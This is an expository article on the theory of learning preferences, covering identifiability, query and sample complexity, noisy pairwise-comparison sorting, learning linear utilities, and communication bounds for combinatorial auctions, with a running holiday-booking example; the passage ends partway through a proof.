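# The computational and query complexity of learning what someone wants

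## What is to be learned, and four ways it can be hard

Preference learning means working out what a person wants from evidence such as their answers to questions, their choices or their behaviour. Economists and computer scientists study versions of it under names such as preference elicitation (asking questions to find out what someone values) and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring someone's aims from their behaviour). *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) lists personalised recommendations, kidney exchanges and the training of large language models among the uses of preference learning. The theory of its complexity covers what a learner can determine from such evidence at all, and how many questions and how much computing and communication the learner needs.

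One small example illustrates most of the ideas. A software assistant has to book a holiday for a traveller, Ana, and starts with no information about her tastes. It can ask her which of two holidays she prefers, look up where she went in past years, or observe what she does once she arrives.

### Orderings, utilities and rewards

An *ordering* is a ranking of the possible outcomes, here the holidays. The notation $x \succ y$ means Ana prefers $x$ to $y$. A *utility function* $u$ assigns a number to each outcome so that $u(x) > u(y)$ exactly when $x \succ y$. Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for the coast, 6 for the mountains and 0 for a city. Many other triples of numbers would give the same ordering.

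A table of numbers gets too long when there are thousands of holidays, so learners usually assume a formula instead. Ge and colleagues use linear utilities, $u(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features of the holiday, such as warmth or quiet, each scored from 0 to 1, and $w$ is a list of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The assistant then only has to learn the weights.

A holiday is also a series of decisions, each of which affects what Ana can do next. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \tau, \mu_0, R, \gamma)$:

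- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, such as "third day, at the coast, raining".
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, such as staying put or taking the ferry.
- $\tau(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$ (the ferry may not sail).
- $\mu_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state.
- $R(s,a,s')$ is the *reward function*, a number for the step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$.
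- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less.

The return is the sum of the discounted rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 2 on three successive days, the return is $1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 2 = 2.62$. The return is a utility function over trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

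### Acting well, predicting, recovering

The assistant might aim to act well for Ana, predict her next choice, or recover her utility function.

Acting well requires learning the least about a person's preferences. Suppose the assistant correctly believes that Ana likes the coast best, but wrongly believes that she ranks the city above the mountains. It books the coast, and its *regret*, the value lost by acting on what it learned instead of on her true utility, is zero. But if the coast sells out, the assistant will wrongly predict that she will choose the city over the mountains.

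Now let it learn the ordering correctly but with the wrong numbers: 10 for the coast, 2 for the mountains, 0 for the city. It will predict every choice between two holidays. But an airline offers a standby fare that leads to the coast or the city with equal chance. If Ana judges gambles by their expected utility, the fare is worth 5 to her, and she would sooner have the mountains for certain, at 6. By the assistant's numbers the mountains are worth only 2, so it buys the fare. To get such decisions right it needs the sizes of the gaps between her utilities as well as their order. (It never needs the zero point or the unit: doubling all her utilities, or adding 3 to each, changes no choice, even among gambles. Ge and colleagues fix the unit by having the weights add up to 1.)

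Ge and colleagues measure error differently for prediction and recovery. Prediction error is the probability that the learned utility $\hat u$ and the true utility $u$ rank a randomly drawn pair of outcomes differently. Recovery error is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

### Four kinds of difficulty

*Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true utility or reward. Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into the data it would produce. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of that data can separate $R_1$ from $R_2$. Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Let $g$ be the function that turns a reward into whatever the learner needs, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice if any two rewards that would produce the same data also have the same value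 of $g$, because the learner can then use either one. The same test applies to utilities. Ana would make the same choices between two guaranteed holidays with utilities of 10, 6 and 0 as with 10, 2 and 0, so those choices are enough for booking the coast but not for deciding on the standby fare. When the evidence is behaviour, unlimited data can only narrow the reward down to the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which that behaviour is optimal.

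A second difficulty is the amount of evidence needed. *Query complexity* is the number of questions a learner must ask the person when it chooses the questions (active learning). *Sample complexity* is the number of observations it needs when it does not choose them (passive learning), as when the assistant learns from Ana's old bookings. Noise in the answers raises both counts by an amount that depends on the noise. Many results assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of A's reward minus B's.

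*Computational hardness* concerns the running time needed to solve a problem even when all the data are available. Say Ana has a list of 100 activities and has told the assistant, for each of the 4,950 pairs, whether the two clash. She will be happy with any ten activities as long as no two clash. The assistant has nothing left to ask her, but it still has to find ten such activities, and there are about 17 trillion groups of ten to try. With 1,000 activities and groups of thirty, half a million answers would still describe her wishes completely, but the number of groups passes $10^{57}$.

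*Communication complexity* is the number of bits that parties with private information must exchange. Suppose Ana and Ben are travelling together. Each has a private list of acceptable destinations, drawn from the same $n$, and they want to know whether any destination is on both lists. A computer can compare two lists almost instantly, but if Ana and Ben are never to make a mistake, some pairs of lists force them to exchange at least $n$ bits. The proof uses the $2^n$ cases in which Ben's list holds exactly the destinations missing from Ana's, so the right answer is always "none in common". If two of these cases led to the same exchange of messages, swapping Ben's lists between them would leave the exchange unchanged in both, since each traveller sees only their own list and the messages. But after the swap, the lists share a destination in at least one of the cases, and the travellers would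 still answer "none in common". The $2^n$ cases therefore need $2^n$ different exchanges, and the longest of those must run to at least $n$ bits. This is only 1,000 bits for 1,000 destinations, but over a billion if the lists are drawn from every possible combination of 30 activities.

### Probably approximately correct

A learner that sees a limited sample cannot guarantee an exactly right answer. Some kinds of choice are rare and may not appear in the sample, and occasionally the whole sample is unrepresentative. *Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, allows for both problems. It requires the learner to reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In the version that Ge and colleagues adapt to comparisons, a class of utility functions is learnable if some number of samples $n(\varepsilon,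 \delta)$ is enough for every distribution over pairs of outcomes. It is efficiently learnable if that number grows no faster than a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the number of weights.

A textbook calculation shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the assistant has a list of $N$ candidate utility functions, Ana's true one among them, and that she answers without noise. It keeps any candidate that agrees with all her answers so far. A candidate with error above $\varepsilon$ survives $n$ random questions with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that any bad candidate survives is then at most $N e^{-\varepsilon n}$, and this falls below $\delta$ once

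$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For 1,000 candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to 231 answers. For $2^{100}$ candidates it comes to only 1,479, because the number of answers grows logarithmically with $N$. But no computer could check $2^{100}$ candidates one at a time, so a small sample complexity does not guarantee a short running time.

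A small error in prediction does not guarantee good action, either. Suppose a learned utility ranks 100 holidays as Ana does, except that it puts her least favourite at the top. It is wrong about only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, an error of 2%, but an assistant that relies on it books her least favourite holiday. So exact recovery guarantees exact prediction, and exact prediction guarantees the best action, but these guarantees can fail when success is approximate. Approximate recovery is safer, because if $\hat u$ is within $\eta$ of $u$ on every holiday, the one the assistant books is at most $2\eta$ worse than the best.

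### What a lower bound rules out

A lower bound is a proof that every method in a stated class needs at least a certain amount of some resource. The bound is usually for the worst case, meaning that each method needs that much on at least one input.

Suppose that Ana would accept exactly one of 1,024 packages, and that the assistant may only ask "Would you take this one?" If she keeps answering no, at least two packages remain possible until the assistant has asked about 1,023 of them. So every method needs 1,023 questions in the worst case.

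The bound is correct but easy to avoid, because it covers only single-package questions, worst-case tastes and an exact answer. If the acceptable package is equally likely to be any of them, the average is about 512 questions. If the assistant has a good guess at Ana's taste and starts with the likeliest packages, it may need three or four. And if it may ask "Is it one of these?" about any group of packages, ten questions always suffice, because each answer can halve the number of remaining packages. Similarly, the PAC definition requires success under every distribution of data, so one contrived distribution is enough to prove that a class is not learnable, even though a learner may still do well on the data that people really produce.

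### NP-hardness and fixed-parameter tractability

Theorists mainly distinguish algorithms that run in polynomial time from those that take longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than $n^c$ for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the size of the input. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Ana's problem of choosing clash-free activities is in NP, since a computer can check a proposed group pair by pair. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP.

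Finding $k$ activities without a clash is NP-complete when $k$ is part of the input, because it is the clique problem restated. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains clique as the search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. He says nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. Either clique and tens of thousands of other problems all have efficient algorithms, or none of them do.

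NP-hardness rules out fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question as still open on 3 December 2026. In November Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof offers no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. Even if P ≠ NP, not every instance has to be hard, and Fortnow points out that programs could still work fine on the cases people care about.

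Some NP-hard problems are hard only when a particular part of the input is large. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if an algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $k$ is some feature of the input and the exponent $c$ does not depend on $k$. Suppose Ana instead wants to keep as much of her list as she can, and will drop at most $k$ activities to remove all clashes. This is also NP-hard in general, but it is fixed-parameter tractable in $k$. At least one activity in any clashing pair has to go, so the assistant tries dropping each in turn, then does the same with another clash in what is left, dropping at most $k$ activities along any branch. For $k = 10$ and 100 activities, there are at most 1,024 final branches, and the whole search takes around ten million steps. Finding ten activities to keep that don't clash seems to allow no such shortcut. Trying every group of $k$ activities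 takes about $n^k$ steps, so the exponent grows with $k$. This problem is *W[1]-hard*, which means that a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the large class W[1]. Most theorists think that is impossible.

A problem that is tractable in this sense can still be slow to solve. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) gives an algorithm that looks for at most $k$ variables in a logical formula such that, whatever values they take, the rest of the formula has a tree-like structure. Its running time is $2^{2^{O(k)}}$ times the length of the formula. If the hidden constant were 1, this factor would be about four billion for $k = 5$ and more than $10^{19}$ for $k = 6$. The paper also shows that the search is W[1]-hard for somewhat looser structures.

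Many hardness results assume more than P ≠ NP, and some of those assumptions have recently failed. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from three-part clauses. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that solving it takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then gave a second refutation. The new algorithms are still far from polynomial. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis had been the reason to believe that no algorithm finds a clique of size $k$ in time $f(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $k$. There may still be no such algorithm, but the hypothesis no longer supports that belief.

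In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that such assumptions were unlikely to be disproved in the near future, and he included the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among them. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), lists two more conjectures disproved in the same month and one, the Unique Games Conjecture, that turned out to be true. Gasarch sees better reason to trust P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would make everything in NP easy, and no theorem of that kind supported the three disproved conjectures. The assumption behind a proof that some preference is hard to learn therefore matters. NP-hardness results stand as they did before October 2026, but a bound that rests on the Exponential Time Hypothesis needs a new argument.

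## Asking which of two things a person prefers

The simplest question to ask Ana is which of two holidays she would rather have. Suppose first that she ranks 20 holidays with no ties and always answers according to that ranking, and that the assistant knows only the holidays' names.

### Counting the possible orders

Ana can answer $k$ such questions in at most $2^k$ different ways. If two different orders led to the same answers, the assistant would return the same ranking for both and get one of them wrong. So $2^k$ has to be at least $n!$, the number of possible orders of $n$ items, which means $k \ge \log_2(n!)$. For 20 holidays, $\log_2(20!) \approx 61.1$, so the assistant needs at least 62 questions. For 100 holidays it needs at least 525, and for 1,000 at least 8,530.

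This bound is nearly exact. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) lists the fewest questions that are enough in the worst case for small $n$. For 20 items, a method that Ford and Johnson published in 1959 needs exactly 62 questions. For 12 to 19 items, even the best method needs one question more than the bound. Stober and Weiß proved this for 16, 17 and 18 items by exhaustive computer search. For 16 items, their program stored about four billion partial rankings before it showed that 45 questions are not enough.

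Finding only the favourite takes 19 questions. Any holiday that has not yet lost a comparison might still be the favourite, so 19 of the 20 must lose at least once, and each question produces one loser. A knockout tournament achieves this minimum. Counting the possible answers gives a weaker lower bound of five questions, since identifying one favourite among 20 takes 4.3 bits. The gap between 19 and 62 questions matters in practice because people have limited patience. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) puts a plausible budget at a few tens of comparisons per person and describes many tens or hundreds as burdensome.

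### When some answers are wrong

People make mistakes, misread questions and change their minds. The usual model assumes that each answer is independently wrong with probability $p < 1/2$ and therefore right with probability $1/2 + \beta$, where $\beta = 1/2 - p$. The assistant can then repeat a question and take the majority answer. After $T$ answers, the right option leads by $2\beta T$ on average, while chance shifts the lead by about $\sqrt{T}$. The majority is therefore reliable only when $T$ is well above $1/(4\beta^2)$.

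Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse a more economical rule, which amounts to asking until one option leads by

$$m = \left\lceil \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} \Big/ \ln\frac{1-p}{p} \right\rceil$$

answers. The probability of choosing the wrong option is then at most $\delta$, and the average number of questions is at most $m/(1-2p)$. For small $\beta$ this is about $\ln(1/\delta)/(8\beta^2)$, so halving $\beta$ quadruples the cost.

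| Answers that are right | Lead needed for 1% error | Questions per pair, on average (at most) | Questions to sort $n$ items, as a multiple of $n\log_2 n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3.75 | 2.28 |
| 60% | 12 | 60 | 43 |
| 51% | 115 | 5,750 | 4,330 |

The last column comes from Gu and Xu's main theorem. An obvious way to sort with unreliable answers is to take an ordinary sorting method and repeat each question until all the results are probably right, but this takes order $n \log^2 n$ questions. Feige and colleagues removed the extra logarithm in 1994, and Gu and Xu found the exact constant. To leading order, sorting with a vanishing probability of error takes

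$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) n \log_2 n$$

questions. Here $I(p)$ stands for the number of bits in a noisy answer, which is $1 - p\log_2\frac{1}{p} - (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$. The $I(p)$ term is the counting bound again, with less than one bit per answer. The other term is the cost of making sure. Even if someone handed the assistant the correct order, it would have to check all $n-1$ neighbouring pairs, each with an error probability of about $1/n$ or less. Gu and Xu prove that a learner has to pay both costs in full. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) applies the same combination of sorting and repeated judgements to ranking language models.

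Finding the favourite still takes fewer questions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* that it takes $n\ln(1/\delta)/D(p)$ questions on average, where $D(p) = (1-2p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. The formula is exact only in the limit as $\delta$ shrinks, but for 20 holidays ($n=20$), 90% right answers ($p=0.1$) and a 1% risk of failure ($\delta=0.01$), it gives about 52 questions. Their method finds the best item in a small random sample, compares everything else with it, and then holds a careful tournament among the few items that seem better.

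All these counts assume that the assistant sees each answer before choosing the next question. If it has to write the whole questionnaire in advance, finding the favourite takes order $n^2$ questions instead of order $n$, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues show in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023). Even without noise, the questionnaire must include all 190 pairs of holidays, because any two might be Ana's top two, and only a direct comparison can show which of those she prefers. If the assistant can instead ask questions in rounds, seeing the answers to each round before writing the next, it needs far fewer. *Instance-Optimality in the Noisy Value-and Comparison-Model* (2018) gives a method that needs order $n$ questions in about $\log^* n$ rounds, where $\log^* n$ is the number of times one has to take the logarithm of $n$ to reach 1 or less. This is at most 5 for any practical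 $n$.

Repeating a question helps only if Ana's mistakes are independent. If she remembers her last answer, or misjudges the mountains in the same way every time, asking again adds nothing. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study the case in which the assistant gets one answer per pair. It cannot recover the true ranking, because it has only one unreliable answer about each pair of neighbours. With order $n \log n$ questions, though, it can find a ranking that, with high probability, puts no item more than order $\log n$ places from its true position. But their method takes $n^{O(\beta^{-4})}$ steps, which is polynomial for any fixed $\beta$. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would be 39 when 90% of answers are right and 10,000 when 60% are. Gu and Xu report a later method that runs in order $n \log n$ time, provided fewer than one answer in 16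 is wrong.

### What known features save

If the assistant knows the holidays' features and Ana's utility is linear in them, it can learn her weights instead of her ranking. Suppose there are two features, warmth and quiet, with weights $w$ and $1-w$. The assistant first asks Ana to choose between a holiday with warmth 1 and quiet 0 and one with warmth 0 and quiet 1. If she takes the warm one, $w$ is above 1/2. The assistant then lowers that holiday's warmth to 1/3 and asks again. Now she takes it only if $w/3 > 1-w$, which means that $w$ is above 3/4. Each answer halves the range of possible values for $w$, so after six questions the range is 1/64 wide and its midpoint is within 0.01 of the true value.

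The $d$ weights can be pictured as a point in a cube with sides of length 1, divided into $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ small cubes with sides of length $\varepsilon$. A well-chosen question rules out about half of the small cubes that remain, so finding the one that contains the weights takes about $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 66 questions, up to constants. Ranking 20 holidays without using any features takes 62 questions, so learning the weights saves nothing in that case. But the 66 questions would be enough to rank a catalogue of any size, except for holidays whose utilities are almost equal.

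No method can improve on this order of growth. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which elicits people's weights for allocating donor hearts, proves a lower bound of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on the number of questions by counting how many distinguishable weight vectors fit into the space. One of its methods uses each answer to cut away part of the remaining space, and it performs well in practice but has no advance guarantee on how many questions it will need.

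Linearity also helps when the options are packages of activities. Suppose each of $n$ activities adds a fixed amount to a package's value, and some rule determines which packages are feasible. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) shows that about $n^2$ comparisons between feasible packages, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find the best one under any such rule. For 100 activities, that is on the order of 10,000 questions, although there may be up to $2^{100}$ packages. Choosing the questions may still take exponential time, because the rule can encode an NP-hard problem such as clique.

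Known features reduce the cost of a full ranking too. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, place $n$ items at known points in a $d$-dimensional space and assume that a person has an ideal point there and prefers whatever lies closer to it. On a map, a comparison of two items reveals on which side of the line midway between them the ideal point lies. These lines divide the map into cells, one for each possible ranking. In general the number of cells $Q(n,d)$ satisfies

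$$Q(n,d) = Q(n-1,d) + (n-1)\,Q(n-1,d-1), \qquad Q(1,d) = Q(n,0) = 1.$$

For 20 holidays in two dimensions, this gives 17,006 rankings, compared with $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ without the map. The counting bound therefore drops from 62 questions to 15. For large $n$, the number of rankings grows like $n^{2d}$, so the bound grows like $2d\log_2 n$.

Jamieson and Nowak's method comes close to the lower bound on average. It adds the items in random order and skips every question whose answer follows from earlier ones, which happens when the dividing line misses the cell that holds the ideal point. Once $k$ items are in place, that cell is so small that a given new line crosses it with probability of order $d/k^2$. The next item brings $k$ possible questions, of which about $d/k$ must be asked, so the total over all items is of order $d\log n$. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions,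 the method used at most twice as many questions as the lower bound. The worst case can take many more, because even in two dimensions some arrangements of items produce a cell with $n-1$ sides, and confirming that the ideal point is inside it can then take $n-1$ questions.

A learner that picks pairs at random loses almost all of this saving. Every cell on the map has at least two sides, and to settle the ranking, the sample must include the pairs that form them. With 20 holidays, a random sample of 134 of the 190 pairs has less than an even chance of settling the ranking.

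If the aim is only to find a good option, utility does not have to be linear. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) gives a method that approaches the lowest point of a smooth convex function using only comparisons, even when each comparison is correct only with a fixed probability above 1/2. Applied to the negative of any smooth concave utility, the method finds a nearly best option.

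### Learning from pairs the learner did not choose

Ge and colleagues work out what a learner can infer about linear utilities from passive data, such as Ana's old bookings. The answer depends on whether the goal is to predict choices or to recover the weights.

If Ana's answers contain no noise, the assistant can efficiently learn to predict them. Let $\Delta = \phi(x') - \phi(x)$ be the difference in features between two holidays. Ana prefers $x'$ to $x$ exactly when $w^\top \Delta > 0$, so the assistant has to learn which side of a plane through the origin each $\Delta$ falls on. This problem is called learning a half-space, and it needs on the order of $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta})$ answers. For ten features, 5% error and 99% confidence, that is about 290 answers, up to a constant factor.

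This guarantee fails if the answers are noisy and the data can be arbitrary. In Bradley–Terry and the other standard models, the chance of a mistake approaches 1/2 as two options approach equal utility. (The formal condition is that the cumulative distribution function $F$ of the noise is continuous at zero.) Ge and colleagues construct a data source that always offers the same pair of options, whose utilities are almost equal. The answers are almost coin tosses, and the number needed to find the better option is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. Because the utilities can be made even closer, no number of answers fixed in advance is enough for every such pair. This matters little for acting well, though, because picking the wrong one of two almost equal holidays leaves Ana almost as well off.

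Efficient prediction becomes possible again if near-ties are rare. Let $\eta$ be the chance of a wrong answer on a randomly drawn pair. The Tsybakov noise condition requires that for every $t$ between 0 and 1/2,

$$\Pr\left[\eta \ge \tfrac{1}{2} - t\right] \le A\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

for some constants $A > 0$ and $0 \le \alpha < 1$. Ge and colleagues also require well-behaved data, which spread equally in all directions, do not pile up at any point, leave no gap around the centre and have exponentially thin tails. On such data, Bradley–Terry noise satisfies the Tsybakov condition. If two utilities differ by a small amount $z$, the chance of error is about $1/2 - z/4$, and well-behaved data seldom produce a small $z$.

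Recovering the weights from passive data can fail even when every answer is correct. Suppose that in each pair Ana faced, one holiday was better than the other on every feature. Her weights are never negative, so she would have chosen the better holiday whatever they were. The assistant can predict every choice of this kind without knowing how she trades warmth against quiet. All her weight could be on warmth, or all of it on quiet. These two weight vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so any estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of them, however many bookings the assistant has seen. People who design questionnaires try to avoid such pairs. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes an earlier framework in which one criterion for a good question is nondominance, meaning that neither option is better on everything.

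Learning from passive data can be slow even when the data are informative. In the example with two features, each pair tests whether $w$ lies above some threshold. If the thresholds fall at random, the interval known to contain $w$ is about $2/n$ wide after $n$ answers. Finding $w$ to within 0.01 then takes about 100 answers, compared with six when the pairs are well chosen.

Noise can make the weights easier to recover. Say one holiday beats another by 0.4 on warmth and 0.2 on quiet. If Ana is perfectly consistent, she always takes it, whether she cares only about warmth or only about quiet. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she takes it 59.9% of the time in the first case and 55.0% in the second, so about 1,100 answers would distinguish the two with a 5% risk of error either way. Ge and colleagues extend an earlier result for Bradley–Terry to any noise for which $F'(z)^2 - F''(z)F(z)$ stays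 above a positive constant. Choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable then gives an error of order $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$, provided that the feature differences in the data vary in every direction. In the holiday example, though, everything the assistant learns about the weights comes from the assumed shape of the noise, so if that shape is wrong, the weights will be wrong too.

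### Letting the learner choose the pairs

Ge and colleagues show that active learning can efficiently achieve both prediction and recovery, with or without noise. Their noise-free method runs a binary search along each of the $d-1$ directions in which the weights can vary and takes order $d\log(\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon)$ questions. For ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, eight halvings in each of nine directions, or 72 questions, are enough if every cut is exact. To make these cuts, the assistant must be free to invent holidays with whatever mix of features the next question requires. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the common objection that such artificial options may make no sense to the person answering.

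With noise, their method repeats each question and takes the majority. If no clear majority emerges, that is useful as well, because it means the true weights lie close to the plane the question was testing. The number of repetitions is of order $\log(1/\delta)/(p_0 - 1/2)^2$, where $p_0 = F(\varepsilon/\sqrt{d-1})$ is the chance of a right answer when the weights are just far enough from that plane to matter. For Bradley–Terry noise, $p_0$ exceeds 1/2 by only about $\varepsilon/(4\sqrt{d-1})$, so the repetitions grow like $d/\varepsilon^2$. (Ge and colleagues' corollary gives the smaller figure of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$, which does not follow from their formula, but the count is polynomial either way.)

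A polynomial number of questions can still be far too many for a person to answer. For ten features, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 95% confidence overall, the method in the proof repeats each of the 72 questions about 42 million times. The number is so large partly because all utilities in this model lie between 0 and 1, so with standard logistic noise Ana would choose the best conceivable holiday over the worst only 73% of the time. If her answers were ten times as sensitive to differences in utility, the number of repetitions would fall by a factor of about 100, to roughly 420,000 per question, which is still far more than anyone would sit through. A better method might need many fewer answers, but the efficient learnability of noisy weights only limits how fast the number of answers grows and doesn't guarantee that a person could give them all.

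### Unknown features and circular preferences

Ge and colleagues assume that the learner knows the features, and Jamieson and Nowak assume that it knows the map. Without that knowledge, the learner has only the holidays' names, and ranking them takes order $n\log n$ questions. An inaccurate map causes errors. Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of their method on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were to one another. A two-dimensional map fitted to all the judgements contradicted 23% of the comparisons. The method, which asked for only 14.5% of the comparisons, contradicted 31% of the full set. More questions could have closed most of the gap between 31% and 23%, but the remaining errors came from the map.

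A missing feature can do more damage to a method that halves the space of weight vectors and never revisits an answer. If Ana turns down a warm holiday because of the long flight, and the list of features doesn't include flight length, the assistant concludes that warmth matters little to her. It then discards every weight vector with a high weight on warmth, and no later answer can bring them back.

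The counting bound assumes that a person's preferences form an order, so it does not apply when they are circular. Ana might prefer the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the coast. No utility function fits these preferences, and if the three are her top holidays, she has no favourite for the assistant to find. If any pattern of answers is possible, no answer follows from the others, and learning all her preferences among 20 holidays takes all 190 questions. Repeating the questions can show whether a cycle is real, because a cycle caused by independent mistakes will disappear as the answers accumulate.

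The assistant could settle for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of Ana's answers. Braverman and Mossel point out that finding this ranking is NP-hard for arbitrary answers, even when the assistant has all of them, although an efficient algorithm can find one that is nearly as good. Their own exact method avoids this difficulty only because it assumes that the answers follow a true order with random errors. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) drops the assumption of a true order and estimates the probability that each item beats each other item.

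Some inconsistency may come from forcing people to choose when they are torn. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* models people with conflicting considerations and lets them reply that they are indifferent or conflicted. In its simulations, a learner that used those replies as evidence learned faster than one that ignored them. In some settings, it learned accurately within a few tens of comparisons per person.

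## Asking for the value of combinations

Ana values a ferry ticket to an island at 40 euros and a voucher for dinner there at 30, but she values the two together at 80 because the ferry makes the restaurant easier to reach. Economists call such items *complements*. Two vouchers for dinner on the same evening are *substitutes*, since the second adds little once she has the first. In both cases, the values of the single items do not determine the value of the bundle.

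When each activity added a fixed amount to the value of a package, about $n^2$ comparisons were enough to find the best package. Without that assumption, each of the $2^L - 1$ bundles that $L$ items can form may have its own value, so there may be over a billion values for 30 items.

Much of the theory comes from research on combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of items such as radio spectrum licences, and the auctioneer looks for the allocation with the highest total value. Auctions without combinations can require very little information from bidders. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2022) show in *Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms* that with a single item and many bidders, the auctioneer can find the winner and the price using little more than one bit of information per bidder on average.

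### Value queries and demand queries

In a *value query*, we ask Ana what a bundle of items is worth to her. Let $v(S)$ be her value for bundle $S$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and suppose that extra items never make a bundle worse, since she can throw them away. In a *demand query*, we give her a price for each item and ask which bundle she would buy. She chooses the bundle $S$ with the highest $v(S)$ minus its total price.

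One demand query can replace a huge number of value queries. Suppose Ana and Ben want to split 30 vouchers to maximise their total value, and Ben values any set of vouchers at the sum of their individual values. The assistant asks Ben what each voucher is worth to him, then shows Ana his values as prices and asks which vouchers she would buy. Her choice maximises her value minus what Ben gives up, so it also maximises the total. This takes 31 questions, however complicated Ana's values are. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, credit the example to the computer scientist Noam Nisan.

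### Why the best split requires a price for every bundle

The shortcut fails when both people have complicated values. Nisan and Segal prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (2006) that no other kind of question can replace it in general. Their theorem covers every way of exchanging messages and holds even if everyone is honest.

The proof relies on *supporting prices*, which assign a price to every bundle, possibly a different one for each person. At these prices, neither Ana nor Ben would prefer another bundle to the one they receive, and no other split would bring in more money. Such prices prove that the split is the best one, because any other split gives at most the same total of value minus price and at most the same total price, so its total value cannot be higher.

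Nisan and Segal show that any exchange of messages that finds the best split also reveals supporting prices. Suppose the exchange ends with Ana receiving bundle $S^*$. Her messages are consistent with several possible valuations. For each bundle $S$, let her price be the largest amount by which the value of $S$ exceeds that of $S^*$ under any of these valuations, and define Ben's prices in the same way. At these prices, neither gains by switching to another bundle. Each person's messages depend only on their own values and what they have heard, so any of Ana's possible valuations may occur together with any of Ben's. The chosen split must be best for every such pair, so no other split can have a higher total price.

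In the worst case, these prices contain everything there is to know about one person's values. Let $M$ be the set of all items, and give Ben the *dual* of Ana's valuation:

$$\tilde v(S) = v(M) - v(M \setminus S).$$

With the ferry ticket and the dinner, Ben's values are $80 - 30 = 50$ for the ticket, $80 - 40 = 40$ for the dinner and 80 for both. Every split is now worth 80 in total. If Ana gets the ticket, for example, the total is $40 + 40$, and if she gets the dinner, it is $30 + 50$.

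Suppose two different valuations, $v$ and $w$, each paired with its dual, led to the same messages. Ana would then receive the same bundle $S^*$ in both cases. As with the two lists of acceptable destinations, swapping Ben's valuations between the cases would leave the messages unchanged.

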